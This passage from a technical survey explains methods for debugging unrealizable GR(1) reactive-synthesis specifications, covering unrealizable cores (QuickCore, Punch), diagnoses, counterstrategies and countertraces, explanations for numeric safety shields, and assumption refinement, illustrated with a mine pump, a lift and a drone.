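An "unrealizable" verdict applies to the whole specification, even if only two of its hundred rules conflict. To locate the conflict, engineers reduce the guarantees to an unrealizable core, a set that is unrealizable under the given assumptions but becomes realizable when any one guarantee is removed.

### Deleting rules one at a time

A strategy that satisfies ten guarantees also satisfies any nine of them, so removing a guarantee never makes a realizable specification unrealizable. It follows that an unrealizable specification stays unrealizable when a guarantee is added. In the game, with the assumptions on the environment unchanged, removing a step rule gives the system more legal outputs, and removing a recurring goal leaves it less to achieve. Maoz and Shalom (2021), in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, call this property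 monotonicity, and all the search methods below depend on it.

The simplest method, linear deletion, removes each guarantee in turn and checks whether the rest is still unrealizable. If so, the guarantee stays out; otherwise it goes back in.

Take the mine pump without assumption 2, and add an alarm as a second output with the rule G(methane → X alarm). This rule is harmless because the system can always sound the alarm. The search runs as follows:

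| Taken out | Guarantees checked | Verdict | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee 1 | Guarantee 2 and the alarm rule | Realizable (never pump) | Put guarantee 1 back |
| Guarantee 2 | Guarantee 1 and the alarm rule | Realizable (always pump) | Put guarantee 2 back |
| Alarm rule | Guarantees 1 and 2 | Unrealizable | Leave the alarm rule out |

The core consists of guarantees 1 and 2. Finding it took three realizability checks after the initial one that showed the specification was unrealizable. For a specification with n guarantees, the search always takes n checks after the first.

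One pass is enough because of monotonicity. The search kept guarantee 1 while the alarm rule was still in the specification, and discarded the alarm rule later. Keeping guarantee 1 is still correct, because if guarantee 2 and the alarm rule are realizable together, guarantee 2 is realizable alone. The resulting core is minimal because every rule in it is necessary, but the same specification may have another core with fewer rules.

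### Delta debugging

Linear deletion is slow when a specification has hundreds of guarantees and the core has three. Delta debugging, which Zeller and Hildebrandt published in 2002 as a way to shrink inputs that make a program fail, tries to discard many rules at once:

1. Split the guarantees into two parts and check each part alone. If one is unrealizable, discard the other and start again.
2. Otherwise, take out each part in turn and check the rest. If the rest is unrealizable, discard the part and continue with what is left.
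3. If neither step discards anything, split the guarantees into twice as many parts and repeat. Stop when every part is a single rule and none can go.

If one rule out of 64 is unrealizable by itself, repeated halving isolates it in at most 12 checks, whereas linear deletion needs 64. In the worst case, the rules in the core keep falling into different parts, and the number of checks can grow with the square of the number of guarantees.

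For the mine pump, the number of checks depends on the first split. If it puts guarantees 1 and 2 together, the first check rules out the alarm rule, and two more show that each guarantee is realizable alone. If it separates them, both parts are realizable and the algorithm has to work with single rules. It then needs 14 verdicts, but ten of these follow from earlier ones by monotonicity, so a tool that stores its results runs only four checks.

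### QuickCore

Delta debugging treats all guarantees alike. QuickCore, the first of two algorithms by Maoz and Shalom, tries to remove recurring goals first, because checking these GR(1) rules requires nested fixpoints and therefore much more computation than checking the others.

1. It checks the specification without any recurring goals. If this is still unrealizable, it drops all the goals and all the recurring assumptions as well. The environment can then win in a finite number of steps, and no finite run can violate a recurring assumption, so these assumptions make no difference. All later checks are plain safety games.
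2. If the specification is realizable without its goals, the core must contain at least one of them. QuickCore runs delta debugging on the goals alone and leaves all other guarantees in place.
3. It runs delta debugging on the step rules, with only the remaining goals in place.
4. It computes the winning region once and then applies linear deletion to the initial conditions. These conditions do not affect the winning region, so for each one QuickCore only has to test whether the system could still be made to start outside it.

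Handling the groups one after another is correct for the same reason as a single pass of linear deletion. A rule that was necessary while other rules were present is still necessary after some of them are removed.

The mine pump has no goals or initial conditions, so QuickCore does little more there than delta debugging. Maoz and Shalom illustrate it with a lift that serves three floors. A passenger's request stays on until the lift reaches that floor and then goes off. The specification has nine guarantees:

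- Start: the lift begins on floor 1.
- Step: it moves at most one floor at a time.
- Idle: it does not move up when there are no requests.
- Grant 1, 2 and 3: it eventually answers a request from each floor.
- Visit 1, 2 and 3: it visits each floor again and again.

Without the six recurring goals, the specification is realizable, since the lift can stay on floor 1. QuickCore then finds that Visit 2 is the only goal needed for the conflict. Of the step rules, it keeps Idle and drops Step. It also keeps Start, because a lift that began on floor 2 could stay there. The core is therefore Start, Idle and Visit 2, which conflict because a lift that starts on floor 1 is never allowed to go up if nobody presses a button.

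Maoz and Shalom tested QuickCore on 40 unrealizable specifications for Lego robots and on 30 artificial variants of a bus arbiter and a data buffer. Third-year computer science students wrote the robot specifications, which come from two collections, SYNTECH15 and SYNTECH17. The table gives QuickCore's running time as a fraction of delta debugging's, averaged over specifications of similar difficulty.

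| Time delta debugging took | SYNTECH15 | SYNTECH17 | Arbiter and buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 s | 0.79 | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| 0.1 to 1 s | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 1 to 10 s | – | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| 10 to 100 s | – | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Over 100 s | – | 0.015 | 0.20 |

On the robot specifications that took longest to analyze, QuickCore was more than 60 times as fast as delta debugging. Most of the gain seems to come from making each check faster, since the median reduction in the number of checks was only 11% to 20%. QuickCore was slower only where delta debugging finished within a tenth of a second.

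The cores were small, typically containing about 5 of 25 guarantees in the robot specifications, and QuickCore's cores were on average only slightly larger than the smallest ones known. Maoz and Shalom did not test whether engineers find such cores useful, and they note that students new to temporal logic may make different mistakes from practising engineers.

### Why one core can mislead

The lift has five more cores besides the one QuickCore finds:

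- Start, Idle, Visit 3
- Idle, Visit 1, Visit 2
- Idle, Visit 1, Visit 3
- Idle, Visit 2, Visit 3
- Step, Idle, Grant 1, Visit 3

In the last of these, the environment calls the lift to floor 1. While that request is on, the lift may go up, but Step limits it to floor 2. The request then turns off, and Idle keeps the lift from reaching floor 3.

Idle is the only rule that belongs to all six cores, so it is the only one whose removal is enough by itself to make the specification realizable. An engineer who has seen only the first core might decide that the lift can start anywhere and delete Start, but this leaves four cores, and the specification is still unrealizable. Deleting Visit 2 instead leaves three.

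The lift is not unusual. Of the 40 robot specifications, 28 had more than one core, 14 had at least five, and four had at least a hundred. Some of these counts may be too low because the search did not always finish in the ten minutes allowed.

### Punch

Maoz and Shalom's second algorithm, Punch, finds every core:

1. Find one core by any method, such as QuickCore.
2. Take each rule of that core out of the full specification and check what is left. If it is realizable, every core contains that rule. If it is unrealizable, there is another core without it.
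3. For each rule of the second kind, repeat the whole procedure on the full specification minus that rule. Rules already known to be in every core need no further testing.

Punch finds every core. A second core must lack at least one rule of the first, since otherwise it would contain the whole first core and would not be minimal. The second core therefore remains complete when Punch removes that rule.

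For the lift, step 2 takes three checks. Removing Idle makes the specification realizable, but removing either Start or Visit 2 does not. The engineer therefore knows, before Punch has computed a second core, that there is more than one and that Idle is in all of them. For the mine pump, step 2 needs no new checks, because the linear deletion above already showed that removing either guarantee makes the specification realizable. There is therefore only one core.

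Punch records whether each set of rules it checks is realizable. Any set that contains a known unrealizable set is also unrealizable, and any subset of a known realizable set is also realizable, so Punch doesn't need to check either. If a core found earlier contains only remaining rules, Punch reuses it instead of computing a new one, so it computes each core exactly once.

A specification can have exponentially many cores, so no method can find them all quickly for every specification. Punch found all the cores of 36 of the 40 robot specifications within ten minutes each. A simpler search, which starts from the full set of rules and removes one at a time in every possible order, finished fewer than half. Of the 30 artificial specifications, Punch finished at most six and the simpler search finished none.

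Georgescu and colleagues (2026) used Punch to find the conflict in their version of the mine pump. They report that the available implementation sometimes returns cores that are not minimal, and that they contacted its developers. Maoz and Shalom had automatically tested every core in their experiments for minimality, so the fault may depend on the specification or on a later version of the code. Engineers can test a core by removing each of its rules in turn, which takes one check per rule on a small specification.

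### Diagnoses

An engineer who knows all the cores still has to work out which changes would break every one of them. Robert Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem compute these changes directly in *Debugging Unrealizable Specifications with Model-Based Diagnosis* (2010), adapting a method that Reiter developed in the 1980s for finding faulty components in a system. They treat the guarantees as the components, and a diagnosis is a minimal set of guarantees whose removal makes the specification realizable. A set is minimal if removing only some of its guarantees would not be enough, so diagnoses can differ in size.

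After some guarantees are removed, the rest are realizable exactly when they contain no complete core. A diagnosis must therefore include at least one guarantee from every core. A set with this property is called a hitting set, and the diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the cores.

The mine pump has one core with two rules, so it has two diagnoses, guarantee 1 and guarantee 2. The lift's six cores give five:

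- Idle
- Visit 2 and Visit 3
- Start, Visit 1 and Visit 3
- Start, Step, Visit 1 and Visit 2
- Start, Grant 1, Visit 1 and Visit 2

Reiter's algorithm produces the smallest diagnoses first and computes cores only as needed, so an engineer who wants to change just one rule can stop early.

Könighofer and colleagues also treat output signals as components. To test a signal, they remove every restriction that the guarantees place on it and check whether the specification becomes realizable. For the mine pump, the pump signal is a diagnosis and the alarm signal is not. This helps when many rules constrain the same output and the engineer has misunderstood how that output should behave.

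The main example is a buffer that passes data from five senders to two receivers, with 110 rules. With an added rule that forbids the buffer from ever storing data, one core contained seven guarantees and three signals. It included several possible places for a repair, such as the rule that makes the buffer answer sender 4, but equivalent cores existed for the other four senders. Only two diagnoses had a single element. One was the added rule, and the other was the signal it blocks.

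Three of the seven guarantees in that core had nothing to do with storing data. They were in the core because, without them, the system could have won by making an assumption fail. An engineer who finds a seemingly irrelevant rule in a core should therefore check whether the system can make an assumption fail when that rule is missing.

Könighofer and colleagues tested 30 faulty specifications with 90 to 6,004 rules. Treating every element of one core as a suspect gave 358 suspects across the specifications, and single-element diagnoses reduced this to 226. Among guarantees alone, the number fell from 177 to 85. The benefit varied widely. In one buffer specification, 44 of the 49 elements in the core were also diagnoses, so computing the diagnoses ruled out only five. The experiments favoured single-element diagnoses because each specification contained just one artificial error. A real specification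 with two independent mistakes may have no single-element diagnosis.

Finding the single-element diagnoses took about five times as long as finding one core. It needs only one more check per core element, but these checks run on almost the whole specification, while most checks in a core search run on small parts of it.

To save time, Könighofer and colleagues first shrink the specification with a quick test. It checks for one simple way the environment can win, which is to keep every recurring assumption true at every step while holding one of the system's goals false. If the environment can do this, the rules are unrealizable. If it can't, they may still be unrealizable, so an exact search then removes any surplus rules. This and similar shortcuts made diagnosis 2.7 times as fast overall.

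*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026), which deals with tasks that end after finitely many steps, defines a realizable core as a realizable set of rules that becomes unrealizable after adding any other rule. The rules left out of a realizable core form a diagnosis. The paper's algorithm finds the realizable core whose rules have the highest total value, so it settles the choice between diagnoses only if someone can put a value on each rule. The same problem arises when a deployed shield has to give up a guarantee.

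### Rules that are not written in GR(1)

Engineers rarely write pure GR(1). The Spectra language also offers operators that refer to the past, counters, monitors (variables that track something during a run), and ready-made patterns such as "every request is eventually granted". A tool translates each of these into GR(1) by adding auxiliary rules and variables, like the mine pump's previous-pump bit.

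The translation can cause a core search to return a set of rules that is not a core. Maoz and Shalom give an example with a monitor a, which starts false and stays true once it becomes true. The specification also requires an output b to be true at the start and to equal a at every step. No system can do this, because a starts false and b must start true. A search limited to the engineer's own guarantees returns the two rules about b, which are not a core because they are realizable without the monitor's starting condition.

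Maoz and Shalom solve this by giving every construct an identifier shared by all the GR(1) rules and variables derived from it. The search then adds or removes a whole construct at a time, and the engineer sees the core in the language of the original specification. Each statement inside a monitor or counter has its own identifier, so the result for this example correctly includes the starting condition.

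A rule that combines several requirements causes a different problem, because a core either includes the whole rule or leaves it out. If the mine's engineer had written both guarantees and the alarm rule as one long formula, the core would be that whole formula, and the search would not show which parts conflict. Splitting the formula into separate rules by hand solves this for simple combinations. *Computing Syntax Tree-based Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf Formulas* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) gives a method for finding the conflicting parts within a formula of any shape. The method applies to finite runs and to contradictions that no run can satisfy. It could therefore explain a conflict such as "always pump" and "eventually stop pumping", but it would find no conflict in the mine pump without assumption 2, which is satisfiable. Schuppan had proposed a similar refinement for unrealizable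 GR(1) specifications, though Maoz and Shalom knew of no implementation in 2021.

Recent work has also made the individual checks faster, which speeds up any core search built on them. Developers check a specification repeatedly while they edit it, so *Evolution Aware Heuristics for GR 1 Realizability Checking* (2025) reuses work from earlier versions. This suits debugging, since each attempted repair changes only a few rules.

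### Finding the rules that block the task

The same methods can help when a shield exists but is over-restrictive. In *Debugging Formal Specifications Using Simple Counterstrategies* (2009), Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem show how to treat a conflict with the designer's intentions as unrealizability. The engineer adds a guarantee that requires the behaviour the specification should allow, and then looks for an unrealizable core.

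In the stricter mine specification from earlier, the system can satisfy the methane rule only by never pumping. If the engineer adds the goal GF pump, the specification becomes unrealizable. The core contains only the new goal and the methane rule, and excludes harmless guarantees such as an alarm rule. Because the engineer chose the new goal deliberately, the problem is probably in the methane rule or in the abstraction that lets methane arrive without warning.

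### Wrong rule or missing assumption

A core does not show which of its rules is wrong. In the mine pump example, removing either guarantee 1 or guarantee 2 restores realizability. Someone who knows about mines would give up the drainage rule before the explosion rule, but the formulas don't contain that knowledge.

The core may also contain no wrong rules, because whether rules conflict depends on the assumptions. Here, restoring assumption 2 removes the conflict without changing either guarantee.

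Könighofer and colleagues take the assumptions as correct and look for faults only in the guarantees and outputs. They considered including assumptions among the possible faults but rejected the idea because every assumption would then count as a diagnosis, however irrelevant it was. Replacing any assumption with a statement that is always false makes the whole specification trivially realizable, since the system no longer has to meet any guarantee.

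In six of the 30 specifications they tested, they introduced the error by deleting an assumption. For two of these six, both versions of the bus arbiter, the method identified a single guarantee as the rule to change. That guarantee was correct, and an engineer who followed the diagnosis would have weakened it for no reason. Narrowing the diagnosis to a few guarantees is therefore no evidence that the fault is among them.

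A related search examines assumptions, but it starts from a realizable specification. Shalom and Maoz (2023), in *Which of My Assumptions are Unnecessary for Realizability*, look for a minimal set of assumptions that keeps the specification realizable. For the original mine pump, this set contains only assumption 2. They found that unnecessary assumptions are very common. Removing them gives controllers that work in more environments. The search can identify superfluous assumptions, but not ones the engineer forgot to include. To find a missing assumption, the engineer needs to see which moves the environment uses to win, which a counterstrategy records.

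## Showing how the environment defeats the specification

An unrealizable core identifies rules that cannot hold together, but not the events that bring them into conflict. A counterstrategy shows those events. It is a strategy for the environment that obeys the assumptions and forces the system to break a guarantee. Every unrealizable GR(1) specification has one, because either the system or the environment always has a winning strategy in a GR(1) game.

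Georgescu and colleagues (2026) define three ways a counterstrategy can win. The system may be unable to satisfy its initial conditions, it may be forced to break a step rule, or it may meet a recurring goal only finitely often while the environment meets all of its own infinitely often. The counterstrategy for the mine pump without assumption 2 forces the system to break a step rule, and the one for the variant that gives methane priority keeps the system from meeting its recurring goal, GF ¬highwater.

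### Solving the opposite game

The realizability check uses Pre(X), the states from which the system can force the game into X in one step. Finding a counterstrategy requires the same operation for the environment. Let Force(X) be the set of states where the environment can choose a permitted input such that every legal output leads into X. Force(X) is the complement of Pre(not X).

For a specification with only step rules, the algorithm starts from the empty set and applies Force repeatedly. It adds each state in the same round in which the realizability check removes it. For each state, it also records the input that brought the state into the set, and these inputs make up the counterstrategy.

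Recurring goals need nested fixpoints again. Könighofer (2009), in *Debugging Formal Specifications with Simplified Counterstrategies*, lists the rules for turning the system's computation into the environment's. They exchange the two operations, exchange least and greatest fixpoints, and negate the conditions. Applied to GR(1), they give the environment's winning region as

μZ. ⋁ⱼ νY. ⋀ᵢ μX. [ (¬Jⱼˢ ∨ Force(Z)) ∧ Force(Y) ∧ (Jᵢᵉ ∨ Force(X)) ]

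The environment picks one goal j and keeps it false forever (Y) while making each recurring assumption i true in turn (X). It may let the goal come true if it can then move to a state where it already has a winning strategy (Z). It has to remember which goal it is blocking and which assumption comes next. According to *Spectra*, the language's tools find counterstrategies by solving this kind of game, called a Rabin game.

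For example, in the methane-priority variant under the assumption GF ¬methane, the environment keeps the water high and brings methane at every second step. The methane keeps the goal blocked, and the steps without it satisfy the assumption.

### A graph and a game

In the counterstrategy for the original mine pump without assumption 2, the environment makes high water and methane true together at the start, and the two guarantees conflict at the next step.

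As a graph, this counterstrategy has a starting node and two arrows, one for each pump setting the system might choose alongside the first inputs, and both lead to a dead end. In general, each node represents a game state together with the environment's memory, and each arrow is labeled with the inputs and outputs of one step. The graph branches on the system's choices. The environment needs only one winning input at each node, so Könighofer advises fixing a single input there to keep the graph small.

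He also turns the counterstrategy into an interactive game. The tool plays the environment, and the engineer plays the system and tries to keep all the rules. Engineers usually have an implementation in mind when they write a specification, and the game shows where that implementation fails. In the mine, an engineer who expects the pump to follow the water level would switch it on at the second step and break guarantee 2, but switching it off instead would break guarantee 1. Könighofer suggests using the graph as a "cheat sheet" during the game, so that the engineer can rule out some moves without playing them.

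Before the game starts, his method reduces the specification to an unrealizable core. Removing guarantees alone can make the game harder to follow, because the engineer then has more legal outputs to try, so the method also removes output signals not involved in the conflict. If the mine has an alarm, for example, keeping its signal would give the engineer four combinations of outputs to consider at each step instead of two. The method keeps all the assumptions, since without them the environment might win by doing something the engineer had ruled out. Any counterstrategy for the reduced specification also defeats the full one.

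### Countertraces

The environment can defeat the mine pump specification with inputs fixed in advance. Könighofer calls an infinite sequence of inputs a countertrace if no sequence of outputs satisfies the specification for it. Without assumption 2, the mine pump has a countertrace with high water and methane together at the first step and neither at any later step. The longer attack that empties the winning region is also a fixed sequence. Methane alone, then neither, then both defeats the system from any state of the game.

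A countertrace is easier to understand than a branching strategy because the engineer can read it from start to finish before trying any outputs. But some unrealizable specifications don't have one. The earlier over-restrictive shield forbids the pump from being on at the step before methane arrives, and adding the goal GF pump exposes the problem. Permanent methane is then a countertrace, because it leaves no step at which the pump may run. The engineer might object that gas always clears eventually and add the assumption GF ¬methane.

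No countertrace remains, because a system that knew in advance any fixed sequence in which methane is absent again and again could pump just before each methane-free step. The specification is still unrealizable, because a real system doesn't know the future. The environment can bring methane whenever the pump was on at the previous step and keep the mine clear otherwise. The system then breaks the methane rule if it ever pumps and misses its goal if it never does.

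Deciding whether a countertrace exists is expensive. The obvious method removes the outputs from the game and then complements the resulting automaton, which can make it exponentially larger. Könighofer instead uses a quick search that starts from a counterstrategy and keeps track of every position the game might have reached, given all the outputs the system could have chosen. At each step, the search looks for one input that the counterstrategy allows in all of these positions. In the methane-priority variant, before the engineer adds any assumption about methane, it runs as follows:

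1. The environment makes both inputs true. The pump may be on or off.
2. Making both true again is a winning move in either position. The earlier methane forces the pump off, so the pump is now off and may or may not have been on before.
3. The environment makes both true once more. The pump has now been off for two steps, which was already a possible position at step 2.

The search can stop here, because the same input will keep working. The countertrace is high water and methane at every step.

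If no single input works for all the positions, the search fails. This can happen even when a countertrace exists, because the counterstrategy may leave out some winning moves or because an earlier input was a poor choice. The number of steps can in theory grow exponentially with the number of positions, but no search in Könighofer's experiments took more than ten steps.

### When the graph has thousands of states

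*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes debugging a larger specification. The developers found simple mistakes on their own, such as a step rule that left out an alternative. In harder cases, they played against a counterstrategy, which often helped them understand the problem better. But when they added an environment variable to one version of the forklift, the counterstrategy had 3,735 states. Their tool's generated code for playing the game was too large to compile, and generating a detailed printout ran out of memory, so they traced moves by hand through a simpler text file.

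Counterstrategies grow this large because each state lists a value for every variable in the specification, so two situations that differ only in an irrelevant variable become separate states. In *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019), each state also lists the values of additional memory variables. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013), which uses counterstrategies to generate missing assumptions, identified compact symbolic representation as the key challenge in working with larger counterstrategies.

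*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) proposed one such form, the abstract counterstrategy. In its example, a system has to count requests modulo 4, but a mistake in the specification lets the counter overflow. The abstract counterstrategy is a single table row in which the counter climbs from 0 to 3 and the system then has no legal value left. The row omits everything irrelevant to the conflict.

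*A Symbolic Justice Violations Transition System for Unrealizable GR(1) Specifications* (Kuvent, Maoz and Ringert, 2017) represents a counterstrategy as a transition system over sets of states rather than individual states. In this field, "justice" commonly refers to a condition that must hold infinitely often, so a justice violation is a failure to meet a recurring goal. The paper annotates the transition system with invariants, which are conditions that hold throughout a set of states. These invariants show how the environment forces the violation.

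In the methane-priority mine, for instance, the environment wins by staying in states where both inputs are true. One group with the invariant "highwater and methane" covers all of these states. Adding eleven unrelated outputs could multiply the number of states by 2,048 without changing the group's description.

Kuvent and colleagues tested the method on 14 unrealizable specifications for Lego robots and on benchmarks from earlier work. Ordinary counterstrategies often contained thousands of states, and in most cases the new representation was much smaller. It was also quicker to compute, because the algorithm works on sets of states instead of listing them individually. The size of the speedup is less clear, because Kuvent and colleagues describe the computation as orders of magnitude faster in the abstract on the research group's website, but only as faster in the version they deposited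 at the University of Leicester.

The tool also lets the engineer play against the environment, using either sets of states or concrete values. This helps when an invariant is too general to suggest an actual sequence of events. Maoz and Ringert later used the same representation in *Symbolic Repairs for GR(1) Specifications* to infer missing assumptions.

### Short explanations for shields over numbers

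Another way to avoid a huge graph is to look for a short win for the environment before computing a complete strategy. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) describes such a search, which allows longer and longer input sequences until it finds a set where every system strategy fails on at least one sequence.

Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to safety shields whose inputs and outputs are numbers. They unroll the specification φ into k copies, one for each step, and use a solver to check whether the environment can force a violation within those k steps. Requirements that refer to a time after the last copy count as satisfied, so the environment cannot win just because the unrolling ends. The search starts with k = 1 and increases k until it succeeds or reaches a limit.

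In an unconditional explanation, the environment fixes all its moves in advance, as in a countertrace. With x for inputs and y for outputs, the question for the solver is whether

∃x₀, …, xₖ₋₁ ∀y₀, …, yₖ₋₁ ¬(φ₀ ∧ … ∧ φₖ₋₁)

is true: are there inputs such that, for all outputs, at least one copy of the specification fails?

In their integer example, an x below 2 requires the next y to be above 1, and an x of at least 2 requires the current y to be below x. With k = 1, only the second rule applies, and the system can always choose an integer below x, so the environment cannot win. With k = 2, the solver finds the winning inputs x = 1 followed by x = 2, which require the second y to be both above 1 and below 2. The second input must be 2, because x = 3 would allow y = 2, but the first could be any integer below 2.

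A conditional explanation lets the environment see each output before it chooses the next input. The order of the quantifiers changes to match:

∃x₀ ∀y₀ ∃x₁ ∀y₁ … ∃xₖ₋₁ ∀yₖ₋₁ ¬(φ₀ ∧ … ∧ φₖ₋₁)

The answer is no longer a list of numbers, since every input after the first may be a function of earlier outputs. Another of their examples shows the difference. It has four rules for integers:

- If x is below 5, y must be above 9 three steps later.
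- If x is between 5 and 9, the next y must be above 9 if the current y is negative, and at most 9 otherwise.
- If x is between 10 and 15, y must be below x.
- If x is above 15, y must be above x.

The environment can win in four steps without looking at the outputs. It plays a number below 5, makes any two moves, and then plays 10, which requires y to be both above 9 and below 10. If it can look at the outputs, it needs only two steps. It first plays 7 and checks the sign of y. If y is negative, it plays 10, and the next y must again be both above 9 and below 10. Otherwise, it plays 18, and the next y must be both at most 9 and above 18.

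Rodríguez and colleagues put the dividing line in this strategy at y = 5 instead of 0, which seems to be a slip. With their line, the environment would play 10 when y is 3, and the system could safely answer with 9.

### What a successful or failed search proves

Both kinds of search are sound, so if either finds an explanation, the specification is unrealizable. The unconditional search, unlike the other, is incomplete, because many unrealizable specifications have no winning sequence of any length that ignores the outputs. An engineer who finds no unconditional explanation therefore cannot conclude that a shield exists.

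The conditional search is complete for safety specifications. If the specification is unrealizable, some number of steps k is enough to show it, because the environment can force a violation in finitely many steps. But nobody knows the right k beforehand, so a failed search up to 20 steps rules out only explanations of up to 20 steps. Rodríguez and colleagues describe their conditional algorithm as returning "unreal" when it reaches its limit without finding anything. A failed search doesn't justify that verdict, and the algorithm should return "uncertain", as their unconditional algorithm does.

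They offer two ways to put the question to a solver:

- **Arithmetic encoding.** The formula goes directly to a solver that handles both numbers and quantifiers. This is simple, and any explanation it finds is valid even for kinds of arithmetic that no algorithm can fully decide. However, the solver may never finish.
- **Boolean encoding.** A translation first replaces the numerical conditions with true-or-false variables, as in the earlier work on numerical shields. A solver for quantified Boolean formulas then finds the environment's moves, and a last step converts them back into numbers. Every check is certain to finish, provided the translation does.

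In the integer example, the translation divides the inputs into x below 2, x equal to 2 and x above 2. It can drop the last group because that group only gives the system an additional option. The Boolean solver returns "below 2, then equal to 2", and the conversion turns this into the input values 1 and 2. Rodríguez and colleagues prove that an explanation of a given length exists in the Boolean version exactly when one exists in the original, so the translation never makes an explanation longer.

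### Running times

They tested both encodings on eight industrial benchmarks. Each benchmark came in two versions, one with an explanation of the required length and one without, which gave 16 cases.

| Search | Encoding | Steps | Cases finished | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Boolean | 100 | 16 | 8 to 14 s, plus 3 to 7 s for the translation |
| Unconditional | Arithmetic | 100 | 16 | 11 to 19 s |
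| Conditional | Boolean | 10 | 16 | 6 to 89 min |
| Conditional | Boolean | 20 | 8 | 8 to 109 min |
| Conditional | Arithmetic | 10 | 11 | 8 to 131 min |
| Conditional | Arithmetic | 20 | 3 | 11 to 117 min |

Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that, for unconditional explanations, the Boolean encoding soon becomes faster than the arithmetic one. Their figures support this only if translation time is excluded. With translation time included, the Boolean encoding was slower in all 16 cases at 10 and 50 steps, and faster in nine of them at 100. Its advantage is much clearer in the conditional search, where it finished every case at 10 steps.

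Industrial specifications often mix short and long deadlines, so a search may need a hundred steps or more. If one rule has a deadline of 0.2 seconds and another of 20 seconds, a model with steps of 0.2 seconds needs 100 of them to cover the longer deadline. At 0.2 seconds per step, a conditional search of 10 to 20 steps covers only two to four seconds. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the environment sees the outputs at only a few chosen points, but they leave the question of whether it is useful to future work.

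### A drone in the wind

The example for shields is a simulated drone that flies to a goal in a square area with four circular danger zones. The developers first train the drone, then write a specification for a shield that should prevent collisions. The specification is unrealizable, and the full environment strategy is too large to interpret, but the search finds both kinds of explanation.

In the unconditional one, the modelled turbulence is so strong that the wind pushes the drone into an obstacle whatever the drone does. The simulation's settings make this plausible, because at full power the drone can move 0.5 units along each axis in one step, while the wind can move it 0.6. A drone flying straight into the strongest wind therefore drifts backwards.

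In the conditional explanation, the drone recovers from one gust and continues towards its goal, but then a stronger gust from the opposite side drives it into an obstacle. This points to a different fault in the model, which lets the wind reverse from one step to the next even though real wind rarely does. A developer who saw only the unconditional explanation might limit the wind's strength and leave the sudden reversals in place.

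### What makes an explanation good

Rodríguez and colleagues rate an explanation by its length and by how often the environment has to look at the outputs, and lower is better for both. If one explanation is shorter but requires the environment to look more often, neither ranks above the other, and they leave the choice to the engineer. In the example with four rules, the four-step explanation is easier to follow, but the two-step one involves a different rule and so reveals a different conflict.

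The physical plausibility of an explanation also matters. In the integer example, a change in x from 1 to 2 is as valid as a change from −1,000 to 2, but if x is a temperature, an engineer will take the smaller change more seriously. Rodríguez and colleagues note that a solver could be set up to favor smooth sequences, but the right preference depends on the application, and they do not develop one. An implausible explanation can still be useful because it may show that the abstraction allows something the real environment cannot do.

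The shortest explanation is not always the most helpful. In the mine with the over-restrictive methane rule, the countertrace of permanent methane led the engineer to add the assumption that methane eventually clears, but the specification remained unrealizable. The environment's strategy of bringing methane as soon as the pump starts reveals the actual problem, which is that the model gives no warning before methane arrives. A tool that stops at the first countertrace would show this only after the engineer had tried the wrong repair.

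Researchers have largely not tested whether any of these forms helps engineers find mistakes sooner. Rodríguez and colleagues measured running times and discussed the drone as an illustration, without involving users. Kuvent and colleagues report results on size and speed. The forklift developers' experience is encouraging, but they were studying their own tools. Ma’ayan and Maoz (2023), in *Using Reactive Synthesis*, came closer to ordinary use by following students for a semester as they specified controllers for patrol robots, traffic lights and a vacuum cleaner, but that study was exploratory and covered the whole process. A controlled test would have to give engineers the same faulty specification with different explanations and compare how many find the fault.

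## Repairing a specification by adding environment assumptions

Assumption refinement adds environment assumptions until the specification is realizable, without changing the guarantees. A counterstrategy describes environment behaviour that defeats the specification, and an algorithm can use it to propose assumptions that rule this behaviour out.

Let φᵉ be the existing assumptions and φˢ the guarantees. The task is to find a formula ψ such that φᵉ ∧ ψ → φˢ is realizable and φᵉ ∧ ψ is satisfiable. Without the second condition, ψ could be false, which makes any specification trivially realizable.

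### Which assumptions to look for

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, require that the environment can keep the assumption whatever the system does, which is stronger than requiring the assumption to be satisfiable. In one example, the specification requires an output to stay on until an input arrives, and the input to eventually arrive. It is unrealizable because the system can't make the input arrive. Assuming that the input eventually arrives is a sensible repair. Assuming that the output is eventually on also makes the specification realizable. Some runs satisfy this assumption, but the system can break it by keeping the output off forever.

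The added assumption should be as weak as possible, since a weaker assumption lets the system work in more environments. But there may be no single weakest one. Suppose the system must either keep its output on until signal 1 arrives or keep it off until signal 2 arrives. It is enough to assume that signal 1 eventually arrives, or to assume that signal 2 does. A single weakest assumption would have to allow every environment that either of these allows, so it could require at most that one of the signals eventually arrives. That is not enough, because the system has to set its output before it has any information about which signal will arrive.

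A logically weaker assumption can also restrict the system. Chatterjee and colleagues show this with a small example that carries over to the mine pump without assumption 2. Suppose we add, in place of assumption 2, the assumption that either high water and methane never coincide or the pump at some point runs after a step without high water. This assumption is weaker because more runs satisfy it, and it does make the specification realizable. But if the agent ever pumped after a step without high water, the assumption would already be satisfied, and the environment could then bring high water and methane together. The shield would therefore have to stop the agent from pumping ahead of time while electricity is cheap, which assumption 2 allows. For this reason, Chatterjee and colleagues look for assumptions that restrict only the environment, even if logically weaker ones exist.

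### Forbidden moves and fair moves

Their algorithm works on the game graph and produces an assumption with two parts. The safety part forbids some of the environment's moves:

1. Mark every state from which the system and the environment could still satisfy the specification if they cooperated.
2. Forbid each environment move that leads from a marked state to an unmarked one.

From a marked state, the system always has a move to another marked state. If the environment is forbidden from making moves that leave the marked states, the game never reaches a state from which the specification cannot be satisfied. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that these moves are the smallest sufficient set to forbid without restricting the system, and that computing the set takes polynomial time in the size of the game.

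In the mine pump example without assumption 2, cooperation between the system and the environment fails only after high water and methane occur together, so the algorithm forbids exactly the environment moves that lead to both. The resulting assumption is the same as assumption 2, except that it restricts the environment only until the system breaks a rule.

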